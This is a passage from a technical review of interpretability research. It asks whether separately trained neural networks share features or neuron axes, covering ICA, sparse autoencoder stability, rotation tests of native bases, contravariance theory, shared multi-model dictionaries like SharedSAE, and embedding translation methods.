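SAE comparisons therefore need a within-model ceiling like the one Mahner and colleagues used for image networks, measured with the same type of SAE, matching method and threshold. Matching only the features that recur reliably within each model would be better still, because if a stable feature has no counterpart in the other model, the reason is more likely to be a difference between the language models.

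Features with similar directions may not have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched features in the image network DINOv2 by removing each one and comparing the effects on the output. A larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6. The paper recommends reporting how many pairs pass alongside how many have a high cosine similarity.

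### ICA axes and SAE features compared

| | ICA | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most one per dimension, or 768 in GPT-2 Small | 16,384 to about 131,000 in the studies above |
| Uniqueness | Guaranteed up to order and sign, if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian | No general guarantee, and training can end in many different solutions |
| Measured stability | 118 of 300 axes reliable across ten runs on English word vectors | 30% to 42% shared between two TopK SAEs, and more with an L1 penalty |
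| Typical data | One million activations per layer | Often hundreds of millions or billions of tokens |

ICA has the stronger uniqueness theorem, but real embeddings don't meet its conditions, and its axes have proved unstable in practice. The stability figures in the table aren't directly comparable because they come from different kinds of model and different tests. Liu and Han call a component stable if it stopped changing during a single run, but a second run from a different starting point might not find it again. The upper limit on how well ICA components can match across large language models is therefore still unknown.

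The compute needed to train SAEs can vary greatly. Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that much smaller SAEs are often good enough for reconstruction. They would be a poor choice for matching features across models, though, because the SAEs that took the least compute to train had the least repeatable features.

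ICA takes little enough compute to run many times on each layer, so a direct test would be practical. Researchers could keep only the components that recur within each model, align the tokens as Ognev and colleagues did, and match the components across GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen. The test would still miss many features because ICA finds a limited number of axes, but failed matches would be easier to interpret.

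## Whether the models' own neurons line up

ICA and sparse autoencoders both build new axes before models are compared. The strictest claim about shared axes is that individual neurons match without this step, so that unit 212 of one model, for example, would have much the same function as unit 590 of another.

A network's native axes are *privileged* if randomly rotated axes would not serve the network equally well. They are *convergent* if separately trained networks end up with the same ones. Native axes can be privileged without being convergent, for instance if two networks each represent single features with single neurons, but the features differ between the networks.

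### The rotation test

The rotation test compares how well two models' units match before and after a random rotation of one model, which changes its axes but not its geometry. De Varda and colleagues applied a version of it to language models. They paired each unit of one model with its most correlated unit in the other, ignoring the sign of the correlation and allowing units to share a partner. They scored the pairs on held-out sentences, first with the native axes and then averaged over ten random rotations. They also searched for the rotation with the highest score to see how far the native axes were from the best available.

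They also tried partial rotations, using fractional powers $Q^{\alpha}$ of the random rotation $Q$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the axes unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ gives the full rotation.

If the native axes were arbitrary, the full turn would not change the match. But if two models had identical scores on 768 uncorrelated axes of equal variance, the turn would lower the match from 1 to about 0.13.

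### Image networks

In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained a slight variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, four times from different random starting weights. The four networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (58.65% to 58.84%). In the first layer, some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, with correlations near 1, while the worst-matched units had a correlation of about 0.3 with their closest counterpart. Agreement was highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lower in between. Using mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, instead of correlation made little difference, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer were the same.

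They also found groups of units that spanned the same small subspace in different networks, but along different directions. Unstable SAE features similarly move around within a stable plane. Even a high correlation between two units doesn't show that native axes are special, since rotated axes might match nearly as well.

Khosla and Williams ran the rotation test on image networks in 2023, using a measure that also works for networks of different widths. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the activity of unit $i$ in one network and unit $j$ in the other, their *soft matching distance* is

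$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert^2}.$$

The table $P$ has no negative entries. With $N_x$ and $N_y$ units in the two networks, each row of $P$ adds up to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$. Each unit therefore has an equal share of its network's weight, which can be split among several units in the other network. If the networks have the same number of units, the best table is a one-to-one matching. Replacing the squared distances with correlations, and the minimum with a maximum, gives a similarity score.

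Splitting the weight prevents a wide network from looking similar to everything. Suppose X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units, three copied from X and three from Y. If each unit in X and Y is matched to the most similar unit in Z, both networks score a perfect 1 with Z. With soft matching, only half of each X unit's weight can go to its copy in Z, so X scores 0.5 with Z.

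Khosla and Williams compared ResNet20 networks trained from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The similarity score fell steadily as they rotated one network's axes, in both early and late layers. The same happened between ResNet20 and another design, VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related CIFAR-100. They concluded that the networks' native axes converge more than chance would predict, though individual units are far from identical across networks.

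#### Contrary evidence

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, also with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They matched units one to one and found that making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed how well two trained networks matched. Except at the smallest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two networks with random weights. They took this as evidence against convergence.

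The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, which has the same geometry. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, which have a different and often simpler geometry. If most of an untrained network's units respond to something like overall brightness, almost any unit will match almost any other, whatever the axes. Training can therefore lower the match between units while increasing the native axes' advantage over rotated ones. Brown and colleagues do show that most of a trained network's units have no close counterpart, which the rotation test alone would not reveal.

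#### Vision, hearing and the brain

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes between individual people, between artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between the brain system for a sense and networks trained on that sense. They also reported practical advantages of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

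The full study appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. De Varda and colleagues describe the native axes of vision and hearing networks as much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models.

### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were Mamba models. They averaged each model's residual stream activations over each of 627 sentences. They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, for a total of 12 pairs.

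The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. It ranged only from 0.020 to 0.022 across depths. The two Pythias matched somewhat better than other pairs, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by a similar amount, so the advantage of native axes doesn't seem to depend on a shared design.

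The best rotation scored far higher than the native axes, again for all 12 models. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are better than random axes but well below the best rotation.

#### Comparison with brain recordings

The same sentences came from two brain-imaging experiments in which people read them one at a time in a scanner. De Varda and colleagues took voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, from areas that respond to language and matched each one to a single unit of a language model. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for every model in both experiments.

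The correlations are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. These figures use the most reliable fifth of the voxels, but even those voxels' responses correlated at only 0.089 and 0.131 on average between two sessions with the same person. Using all the language voxels gives lower scores but the same pattern, and allows a comparison with the best rotation.

| Experiment, all language voxels | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation |
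|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments the native axes are about a third of the way from random to best.

#### Comparison with linguistic features

The next analysis tested whether single units track properties that linguists and psychologists have defined. It used three yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and two sets of human ratings.

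| Target | Native minus random | Models with a positive difference | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct category for a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Links to the senses (6 ratings) | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional tone (3 ratings) | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

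In the grammar tasks, the advantage seemed larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural questions such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

The high scores in the last column are little evidence about neurons in particular. For a single label, the best rotation only has to point one axis along the direction that best predicts the label, and it would be surprising if a neuron already lay there. De Varda and colleagues found that one rotation for all the tasks scored almost as well as separate rotations, but the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, and the models have hundreds of axes to align with them. The comparison between models is more demanding because one rotation has to improve the match for hundreds of units together.

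They also trained linear models to predict each feature from all the units. In every model, a few units had a larger share of the weight with the native axes than after a random rotation. Reading from fewer units might reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

#### Growth during training

Pythia's developers published many intermediate versions of each model, so de Varda and colleagues could follow the native advantage through training. They compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed and data order, at 29 points in training and at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

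Before training, the average difference between native and rotated axes was 0.003, which is not distinguishable from zero. By the end of training it was 0.014, and it had grown at all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens.

The raw scores showed a different pattern. In the four larger sizes, the match between units peaked early, then fell and only partly recovered, and the scores for native and rotated axes rose and fell together. In the two largest sizes, the similarity of the models' geometry kept rising throughout. The advantage for native axes can therefore grow while the match between units falls, which supports the reconciliation of the two 2023 studies of image networks.

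### A small but consistent effect

The difference of 0.021 is easy to overstate because it is consistent. The p-value of 0.0005 is the lowest possible with 12 pairs, equal to the chance of 12 coin tosses all landing on the same side. It suggests that the difference is probably real but doesn't measure its size. The pairs also aren't independent, because they all include Pythia-160M, and a quirk of that model could affect every result. The training study makes this less worrying, since the difference also appeared at the four other model sizes it tested, although all the models were still Pythias.

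A correlation of 0.27 means that a unit's best partner accounts for about 7% of its variance on new sentences, compared with about 6% for a randomly rotated axis. Knowing exactly what a unit does in one model would therefore usually be very little help in understanding its partner in another.

Rotated axes probably match so well because a few strong directions dominate the residual stream. Suppose one direction carries a quarter of the variance in each of two models and is identical in both. A typical axis in either model, native or rotated, then correlates with that direction at about √0.25 = 0.5, so two arbitrary axes correlate with each other at about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. De Varda and colleagues found an extreme case in the late layers of the largest GPT-2, where every unit shares one direction with the same sign. Whitening both models before the test would remove this shared background and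 might make the contrast clearer, but it would also give more weight to noisy directions.

The mean gain of 0.021 over 768 units may also hide a lot of variation. It could come from every unit matching very slightly better, or from 23 units gaining 0.7 each while the rest gain nothing. The second case would be far more useful to someone interpreting the model, who could study only those few units. Publishing the gain for each unit would show which is closer to the truth.

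### Why native axes might converge

#### Functions that act on single units

The most obvious cause of alignment is the nonlinear function that many layers apply to each unit separately. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) isolates the function's influence in small networks, including one trained on handwritten digits, where the function's special directions differed from the ordinary coordinates. The activations lined up with the function's directions rather than the coordinates, which suggests that the function causes the alignment.

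Brown and colleagues showed that such layers work better with some axes than others. They took a small image network with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then repeated this for each following layer in turn. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. The original axes are clearly privileged, although the paper argues that they don't converge.

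In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image networks on CIFAR-10, pushing some towards the axes of a reference network and others away from them. The networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, whichever layer was aligned, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But the soft matching score that guided the training depends on geometry as well as axes. Pushing a network away from a good solution could harm its geometry, which alone might lower its accuracy. A fairer control would push networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry but different axes.

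#### Contravariance theory

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that native axes must converge under certain conditions. The name refers to Cao and Yamins's earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should resemble one another.

The proof depends on where a network's response bends, or changes slope. For example, a layer in network A might have two units, with values $z_1$ and $z_2$ just before a function sets negative numbers to zero. Whatever the next layer computes from them can bend only along the lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$. If network B has the same information on axes turned by 45 degrees, its units cross zero along the lines $z_1 = z_2$ and $z_1 = -z_2$, so the bends appear there instead. No linear map between the next layers can move or remove a bend. If the two networks are still linear transformations of each other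 at the next layer, their bends must coincide, so their axes must also match, up to order and scale.

This works only for units that the network uses, meaning that their values cross zero on real inputs and later layers respond to them. Yamins and Nayebi measure the hardness of a task by $m$, the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given design can solve it at that layer. If the layer has $d$ units, and two successful networks agree linearly both there and at the next layer, then

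$$\text{share of matching axes} \ \geq\ \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a layer has 1,000 units and every network needs at least 700 of them to do the task, at least 70% of the axes must match.

A second theorem removes the need to assume agreement at two neighbouring layers. It shows that if two networks agree linearly at a late layer, the agreement spreads backwards through the earlier ones, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". This requires *minimal* networks, whose layers contain no redundant units, and it can fail for some exceptional settings of the weights. A random choice of weights would almost never hit one of these settings, but training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptions.

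Yamins and Nayebi argue that most units in trained networks are probably in use, because larger models keep improving when they get more data and computing power. This is suggestive but doesn't measure $m$, which they propose estimating by removing units or retraining narrower networks. Both theorems also have versions for networks that agree only approximately, but these contain constants that nobody has calculated for real models, so it is unclear whether they guarantee any matching axes in practice.

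The theory is at least compatible with the negative result of Brown and colleagues. Making a network 32 times wider increases $d$ without making the task harder, so the guaranteed share of matching axes falls by a factor of 32.

#### The residual stream

The theorems cover the feed-forward and attention parts of a transformer but not its residual stream, where de Varda and colleagues made their measurements. Each part of the network reads the residual stream through a matrix of weights, which can compensate for a rotation of the stream, and the stream's coordinates introduce no nonlinearity themselves. Yamins and Nayebi can therefore show that two residual streams should match up to a linear transformation, but not that their axes should match. They suggest that this explains a 2025 negative result for vision transformers, which relied on matching units in the residual stream.

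The small advantage in language models doesn't contradict the theory, which gives conditions under which axes must match but doesn't rule out matches when those conditions aren't met. The advantage does need another cause, though. De Varda and colleagues consider one possible cause, Adam, the standard method for updating weights in training, which Caples and Neuhaus had earlier linked to privileged axes in the residual stream.

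The Adam optimizer scales each weight's step separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so the path of training depends on the coordinates even if nothing in the network's design does. The gradient is the direction in which the error changes fastest. If it is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves along the line through (3, 4), however the coordinates are rotated. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the original (3, 4) direction.

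This explains why a model might have privileged axes in its residual stream, but not why two models would have the same ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest a link through the feed-forward neurons, whose axes may converge for the reasons Yamins and Nayebi give. If Adam leads a residual coordinate to receive most of its input from a few of these neurons, the coordinate could behave like them and so also resemble neurons in other models. The advantage grows during training, which fits this account but would also fit any other learned cause. Training two models with an optimiser that treats all directions alike, then repeating the rotation test, would be much more informative.

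Some evidence suggests that coordinates can pass from one part of a residual network to another. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image networks that shared only their first two blocks, which were kept frozen. The later layers then matched considerably better unit by unit, even though the second network had learned them from scratch. Independently trained language models share no such blocks, which may be one reason their coordinates match so weakly.

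### Readable neurons are a separate question

Late in 2026, two groups argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. In October, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. In November, Anthropic reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

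These claims concern what neurons mean within a model. They would be true of two models in which every neuron had a clear function, even if the models had no functions in common. The result of de Varda and colleagues also does not show that neurons are interpretable. As they point out, a native axis can carry more information about a target than a random direction does without representing a single thing.

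The two lines of work also cover different neurons. The recent arguments for readable neurons mostly concern the feed-forward layers, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit, while the 12-model comparison used the residual stream. Running the rotation test on feed-forward neurons would connect the two and also test contravariance theory. If language models nearly meet the theory's conditions, rotation should lower the match between feed-forward neurons by much more than 0.021. A drop of about that size would suggest that the models have many redundant units, or that next-word prediction allows more varied solutions than the theory assumes.

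## What shared axes would change in interpreting models

Labelling a language model's features takes a lot of work, and researchers usually start again with each new model. Four models, each with a sparse autoencoder of 32,768 features, need 131,072 labels. If the models had the same features, each label would apply to all four, and 32,768 would be enough.

Separately trained SAEs don't provide labels that can be reused across models, because a feature in one model usually has only a rough counterpart in another. SharedSAE (Ognev et al., September 2026) trains a single dictionary on several models together and is the main test so far of whether labels can be reused.

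### One dictionary for four models

The four models are small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 8319, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. For each stretch of text, model $m$'s encoder produces a list $a_m$ of non-negative scores, one per feature, as in an ordinary SAE.

Only 128 features stay active. Half of the time, training selects them *jointly*, by adding up the scores from all the models and keeping the 128 highest totals:

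$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right).$$

The other half of the time it selects them *solo*, using the scores of one randomly chosen model. Dividing by the length $\lVert a_m\rVert$ matters because typical activations can be up to about a thousand times larger in one of these models than in another. When Ognev and colleagues left this step out of an early version, Gemma supplied 93% of the total and practically determined the selection.

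All four models use the same 128 features, however training selects them, but each model has its own scores for those features. The loss trains each decoder to rebuild its own model's activation, both from that model's scores and from the other models' scores. Training includes solo selection because someone who wants to interpret Llama will usually want to run only Llama.

On new text, the shared dictionary with solo selection explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues also replaced the models' activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the models predicted the next token. On a scale from 0 (no better than using the average activation) to 1 (as good as using the original activations), the shared dictionary scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963.

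To measure agreement, they correlated each feature's scores between pairs of models, again with solo selection. The median correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for separate SAEs matched after training. On an average token, all four models shared 59 of the 128 selected features, while about three would be expected by chance.

### How well labels carry over

Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 features blind. For each feature they wrote four labels, one per model, based on the texts that activated the feature most strongly in that model, and compared the labels only afterwards. For 88 of the features, all four labels named the same concept. But the sample was favourable, because they had chosen mostly features that all the models used and whose scores already correlated well.

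They also drew 100 features across the range of activation frequencies, without regard to agreement, and scored automatically written labels for clarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 17% of the shared labels reached 0.9 in at least one model. The published percentages imply that these labels reached 0.9 in about two and a half of the four models on average, so a label that reaches 0.9 in one model also does so in roughly half of the other three.

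Labels for separate SAEs were no clearer than shared ones. Between 4% and 10% reached 0.9 in their own model, compared with 11% for shared labels averaged over the four models. Reusing labels can save a lot of repeated labeling, but many features don't get a clear label.

A dictionary is more useful if researchers can add models that come out later. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder, a decoder and biases for each new model. The training target was the features that the original models selected. They left out each of the four models in turn and then attached it, which took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU. The attached models reached about 98% of the explained variance of their own SAEs. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different kind of attention in most of its layers, reached 97%. Hunyuan-1.8B and an instruction-trained version of Llama slightly exceeded their own SAEs.

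### Agreement by construction

Joint training rewards agreement, so the training itself creates some of the agreement found afterwards. An earlier method, *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), shows how large that part can be. *SPARC* trained one dictionary of 8,192 features on the image network DINO and on the image and text halves of CLIP. For each feature, it took the 50 pictures that activated the feature most in each network and counted their object labels. To measure the overlap between two networks, it added up the smaller of the two counts for each label and divided that total by the total of the larger counts.

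If one network's pictures show 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other's show 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20) ≈ 0.67. The researchers trained one version with joint selection, one with a reward for rebuilding one network from another's scores, one with both, and one with neither.

| Selection of features | Cross-reconstruction rewarded | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
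| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |

In the bottom row, training does not link a feature in one network to the feature with the same number in another, so 0.17 is close to chance. Cross-reconstruction adds relatively little, and almost all of the agreement comes from joint selection, which lets a feature be active for a picture only if the combined scores select it. The lists of top pictures then come from much the same pool in every network, so they are bound to overlap.

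A shared dictionary can be useful even when the agreement between networks is partly imposed. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used text to locate objects in pictures through DINO, which has no text input, and did nearly as well as with CLIP, with an average overlap with the true outlines of 0.143 against 0.157. But the figure of 0.80 doesn't measure how similar the networks were before the agreement was imposed.

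This is why the solo results for SharedSAE matter. Its median correlation fell only from 0.90 with joint selection to 0.785 with solo selection. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on their language models, the median fell from 0.94 to zero. The zero understates how well SPARC did, because most of the measured features were rarely active, and a heavily used core of about 7,600 features still agreed well.

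#### What a linear map can do

Even good solo agreement has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose the activations of model B are an invertible linear transformation of those of model A, $x_B = x_A M$. Take any SAE for A with feature scores $\sigma(x_A W)$ and decoder $D$, leaving out the biases. Then

$$\sigma(x_B M^{-1} W) = \sigma(x_A W),$$

so the encoder $M^{-1}W$ and the decoder $DM$ give B exactly the same feature scores. This holds for every $W$, including one filled with random numbers. Two models related in this way can always share a dictionary, whether or not a separate analysis of either model would find its features.

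Real models are only roughly linear transformations of one another, but one of Ognev and colleagues' comparisons suggests that this linear relationship accounts for much of the agreement between their features. They took a dictionary trained without Gemma, fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen3's, and used Qwen3's encoder unchanged on the result. The resulting features had a median correlation of 0.72 with those of Llama and OLMo, not far below the 0.785 for an encoder trained for Gemma. The trained encoder and decoder were much better at reconstruction, explaining 98% as much variance as a separate SAE, compared with 69% for the linear map method.

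The solo median of 0.785 is also slightly above the 0.77 for two separate SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model, even though four different models should be less alike than one model is to itself. Training one dictionary removes the differences caused by starting separate SAEs from different seeds, which raises the correlation without making the models more similar.

#### Tests that reduce the training pressure

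Several of Ognev and colleagues' measurements address the effect of joint training at least in part:

- *No reward for cross-reconstruction.* In an earlier and smaller experiment, removing this reward lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still had to use the same selected features during training, so some pressure to agree remained.
- *Blind labels.* Training never used the meaning of a feature. But the texts that most activate a feature largely coincide across models, so the labels were often based on the same passages.
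- *Directions in the decoders.* The arrangement of the features' decoder directions was more similar between models than when the features were paired at random (0.34 against 0.17). This doesn't depend on selection, and the agreement is weaker.
- *New models.* Nobody chose the frozen features to suit Hunyuan or Qwen3.5, yet they describe those models well. The new encoders did learn to imitate the original models' selections.

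These results show that a simple encoder can compute the shared features from each model, so a common description is possible. Determining whether each model would yield that description on its own requires comparing the shared dictionary with independently trained ones.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison for three image networks: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. At each training step, their method (USAE) uses the feature scores from one randomly chosen network to rebuild the activations of all three. They then compared the USAE decoder directions with those of SAEs trained on each network separately, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Only 38% of the features matched for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, while random directions produced no matches.

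They conclude that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge from independent training. That may be true, but SAEs also change with the random seed, so a second independent SAE would probably miss many of the same features. The features most often active in all three networks at once were more likely to have a match in an independent SAE, so independent training seems to find these too.

### Translating embeddings without shared axes

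In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model's space to another's using only the geometry of the embeddings, without paired texts. They were interested in security, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into a known model's space and recover information about the documents.

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, trains on embeddings of a million passages from each of two models, with no passages in common. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. The training also rewards translations that return to the original embedding when translated back and that preserve the inner products between the embeddings of different texts. In a test on one pair of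 models, removing the reward for preserving inner products reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

A translation counted as correct if the embedding nearest to it, out of 8,192, belonged to the same text. Translations between models built on different pretrained networks were correct 82% to 100% of the time. Embeddings from models built on the same network matched almost perfectly even without translation. On medical records, accuracy between models built on different networks was much lower, at 1% to 60%. Accuracy for translations to or from CLIP ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the reported results are the best of several runs.

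*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) translates between models' embeddings with a much simpler method than vec2vec. It groups each model's embeddings into clusters, then pairs the clusters across models so that clusters similar to each other in one model are matched with clusters similar to each other in the other. It uses these pairs to fit a map that is close to a rotation, then refines the map. The method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 samples instead of 2 million, and it runs on an ordinary processor.

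This procedure doesn't identify axes or give them meanings. It needs the two clouds of points to have a distinctive shape, since every rotation would fit two perfectly round clouds equally well. ICA also needs a distinctive shape, but specifically one with long spikes along certain directions. Clusters at unequal distances from one another are enough for Dar's method, even if no interpretable axis runs through them.

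A good translation can also transfer labels from one model to another. Rotations preserve inner products, so if $v$ is a labelled direction in model A and $W$ is the rotation into model B, the direction $vW$ gives each translated item the same score that $v$ gives the original. This works for any direction and doesn't require ICA, an SAE or any other method to find that direction in B.

A particular label may not survive translation even when average accuracy is good. Many of vec2vec's translations have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true embedding, which leaves about 36% of its squared length unexplained. A direction along which texts vary only slightly could lie entirely in that unexplained part, and the translation could still identify almost every text correctly.

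### From recurrence to real units

A rotation can move labels between models, but it gives no indication of which directions are worth labelling. Recurrence might. Spelled out, the argument that a recurring axis is a real unit of analysis has five steps:

1. Separate analyses of separately trained models find matching axes.
2. Neither chance nor the methods of analysis and matching can explain the match.
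3. Training must therefore have led each model to represent something along that axis.
4. Training would do this repeatedly only if the axis helped with the task, so the models use it.
5. An axis that many models use is a real unit, and interpreters should describe models in terms of such units.

SharedSAE, SPARC and USAE can't support the opening premise, because they don't analyse the models separately. The ICA and SAE comparisons support it for some axes, though many of those matches are rough. Ruling out chance and the method itself as explanations for a match requires comparisons with shuffled pairs, random rotations and preferably untrained networks, which can share dimensions without having learned anything. Even if an axis passes these tests, there are objections to the later steps of the argument.

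#### Recurrence may come from common data

Models that learn from overlapping text can share an axis because of patterns in that text. The axis is arguably no less real in those models, and someone who interprets models trained on the web can reuse its label whatever caused the match. But the result may not extend to models trained on different text, such as one trained only on medical records.

When Ognev and colleagues tested their dictionary on Wikipedia articles after training it on other web pages, the median correlation between models fell only from 0.785 to 0.72. The agreement therefore isn't limited to the text used to train the dictionary. They conclude that the shared features are a property of the models, not of the training text. But the four language models had probably all learned from Wikipedia, so the test can't show whether the shared features come from the models themselves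 or from the data they were trained on. Mahner and colleagues reduced a related problem in their comparison of image networks by using pictures that aren't part of common training sets, although the networks' training data still overlapped.

Models trained on shared data can also all learn the same misleading correlation. Ognev and colleagues found evidence of this when they searched for features representing 13 kinds of concept. For each kind, they used eight pairs of texts and selected features that responded in the expected direction in all four models. They then checked what else activated these candidates. Most candidates failed this check, in some cases because the feature followed a topic that tends to accompany the concept. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is correct. The six features they report include one for hedging, with words such as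 "perhaps", and one for the conditional "would".

#### Models may not use a shared axis

Two models can encode the same property without relying on it. Testing whether they rely on it requires an intervention, but the studies of matched ICA axes in word vectors and image networks only compared scores. For sparse features, Ognev and colleagues provide some intervention evidence.

They steered the four models with 12 labelled features, adding each feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model continued 16 prompts. When the added direction was as strong as a strong natural activation, the share of continuations containing the feature's concept rose by 0.16 to 0.22, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength it rose by 0.30 to 0.42, but the text became noticeably less coherent. Random features added at the same strength changed this share by at most 0.04. A feature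 for geological layers worked in all four models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never produced their concepts.

In a larger test, they added 280 features one at a time and compared the 30 tokens each promoted most. The median overlap between models was 0.19, versus zero for mismatched features. This probably understates the agreement, since the geology feature promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen3. But features built on word fragments promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

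The best reply to the objection is therefore that some shared features have effects that fit their labels in several models. Only for those features does this support inferring from their recurrence that models use them. Steering shows how a model responds when someone strengthens a feature, but not whether the model normally depends on it. To test that, researchers would have to remove the feature and see whether the relevant behaviour changes.

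Their automatic evaluation of labels included a score for whether changing a feature has the described effect. This score correlated at only 0.37 between models, while the clarity score correlated at over 0.9. Models can evidently share a readable feature but use it differently.

#### What matters most may be particular to one model

A vocabulary made of shared features could leave out what is unusual about a model, which is often what an interpreter wants to know. Thasarathan and colleagues built a dictionary shared by three networks and found that some of its features were active only in DINOv2. Some of these responded to converging perspective lines or tilted views, and others to geometric details such as the top faces of boxes. These features would help explain what distinguishes DINOv2 from the other two networks.

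Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most important concepts tend to be the most universal. The number of times a concept was active in all three networks at once correlated with its importance at 0.63, and at 0.89 among concepts for which this happened at least 1,000 times. But they measured importance from a concept's average activity, so concepts that are often active will tend to score high on both measures. Mahner and colleagues, whose measure of sharing doesn't depend on how large the scores are, found no relationship. But they found that the less widely networks shared a dimension, the less its scores depended on the category of object shown (rank correlation 0.63). The less widely shared dimensions therefore tend to capture differences among pictures of the same kind of thing.

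SharedSAE seems to suggest that very few features are specific to one language model. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features appeared to belong to a single model, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000 tokens. When Ognev and colleagues tested the 66 least correlated of the apparently specific features without the selection step, only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, were exclusive to one model.

Joint training makes this number hard to interpret. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's activations competes for one of 128 places with features that help to reconstruct all four models' activations, so training discourages it. Model-specific features may therefore be in the variance that the shared dictionary fails to explain. An average over all tokens also gives little weight to rare behaviour. By this measure, the base models' dictionary reconstructs the instruction-trained Llama's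 activations as well as that model's own SAE does, although the model's behaviour may differ from that of the base models in ways that matter a great deal to users.

A shared dictionary of features can help researchers find what is particular to each model. Once they have accounted for the common features, they can look for features that are active in only one model, as Thasarathan and colleagues did, and examine the texts or pictures that the dictionary reconstructs badly. A separate SAE for each model would still be a useful check, because the shared dictionary may have no feature for something that only one model represents.

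### Choosing the right comparison

De Varda and colleagues point out that if models' axes are not arbitrary, similarity measures that ignore rotation miss part of what two models share. How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Do two models treat the same items as similar? | A rotation-blind measure, corrected for chance |
| Can a labelled direction move to another model? | A map fitted on some items, with that direction's scores checked on new ones |
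| Would separate analyses find the same features? | Separate ICA or SAE runs, matched and compared with shuffled pairs, random rotations and repeat runs |
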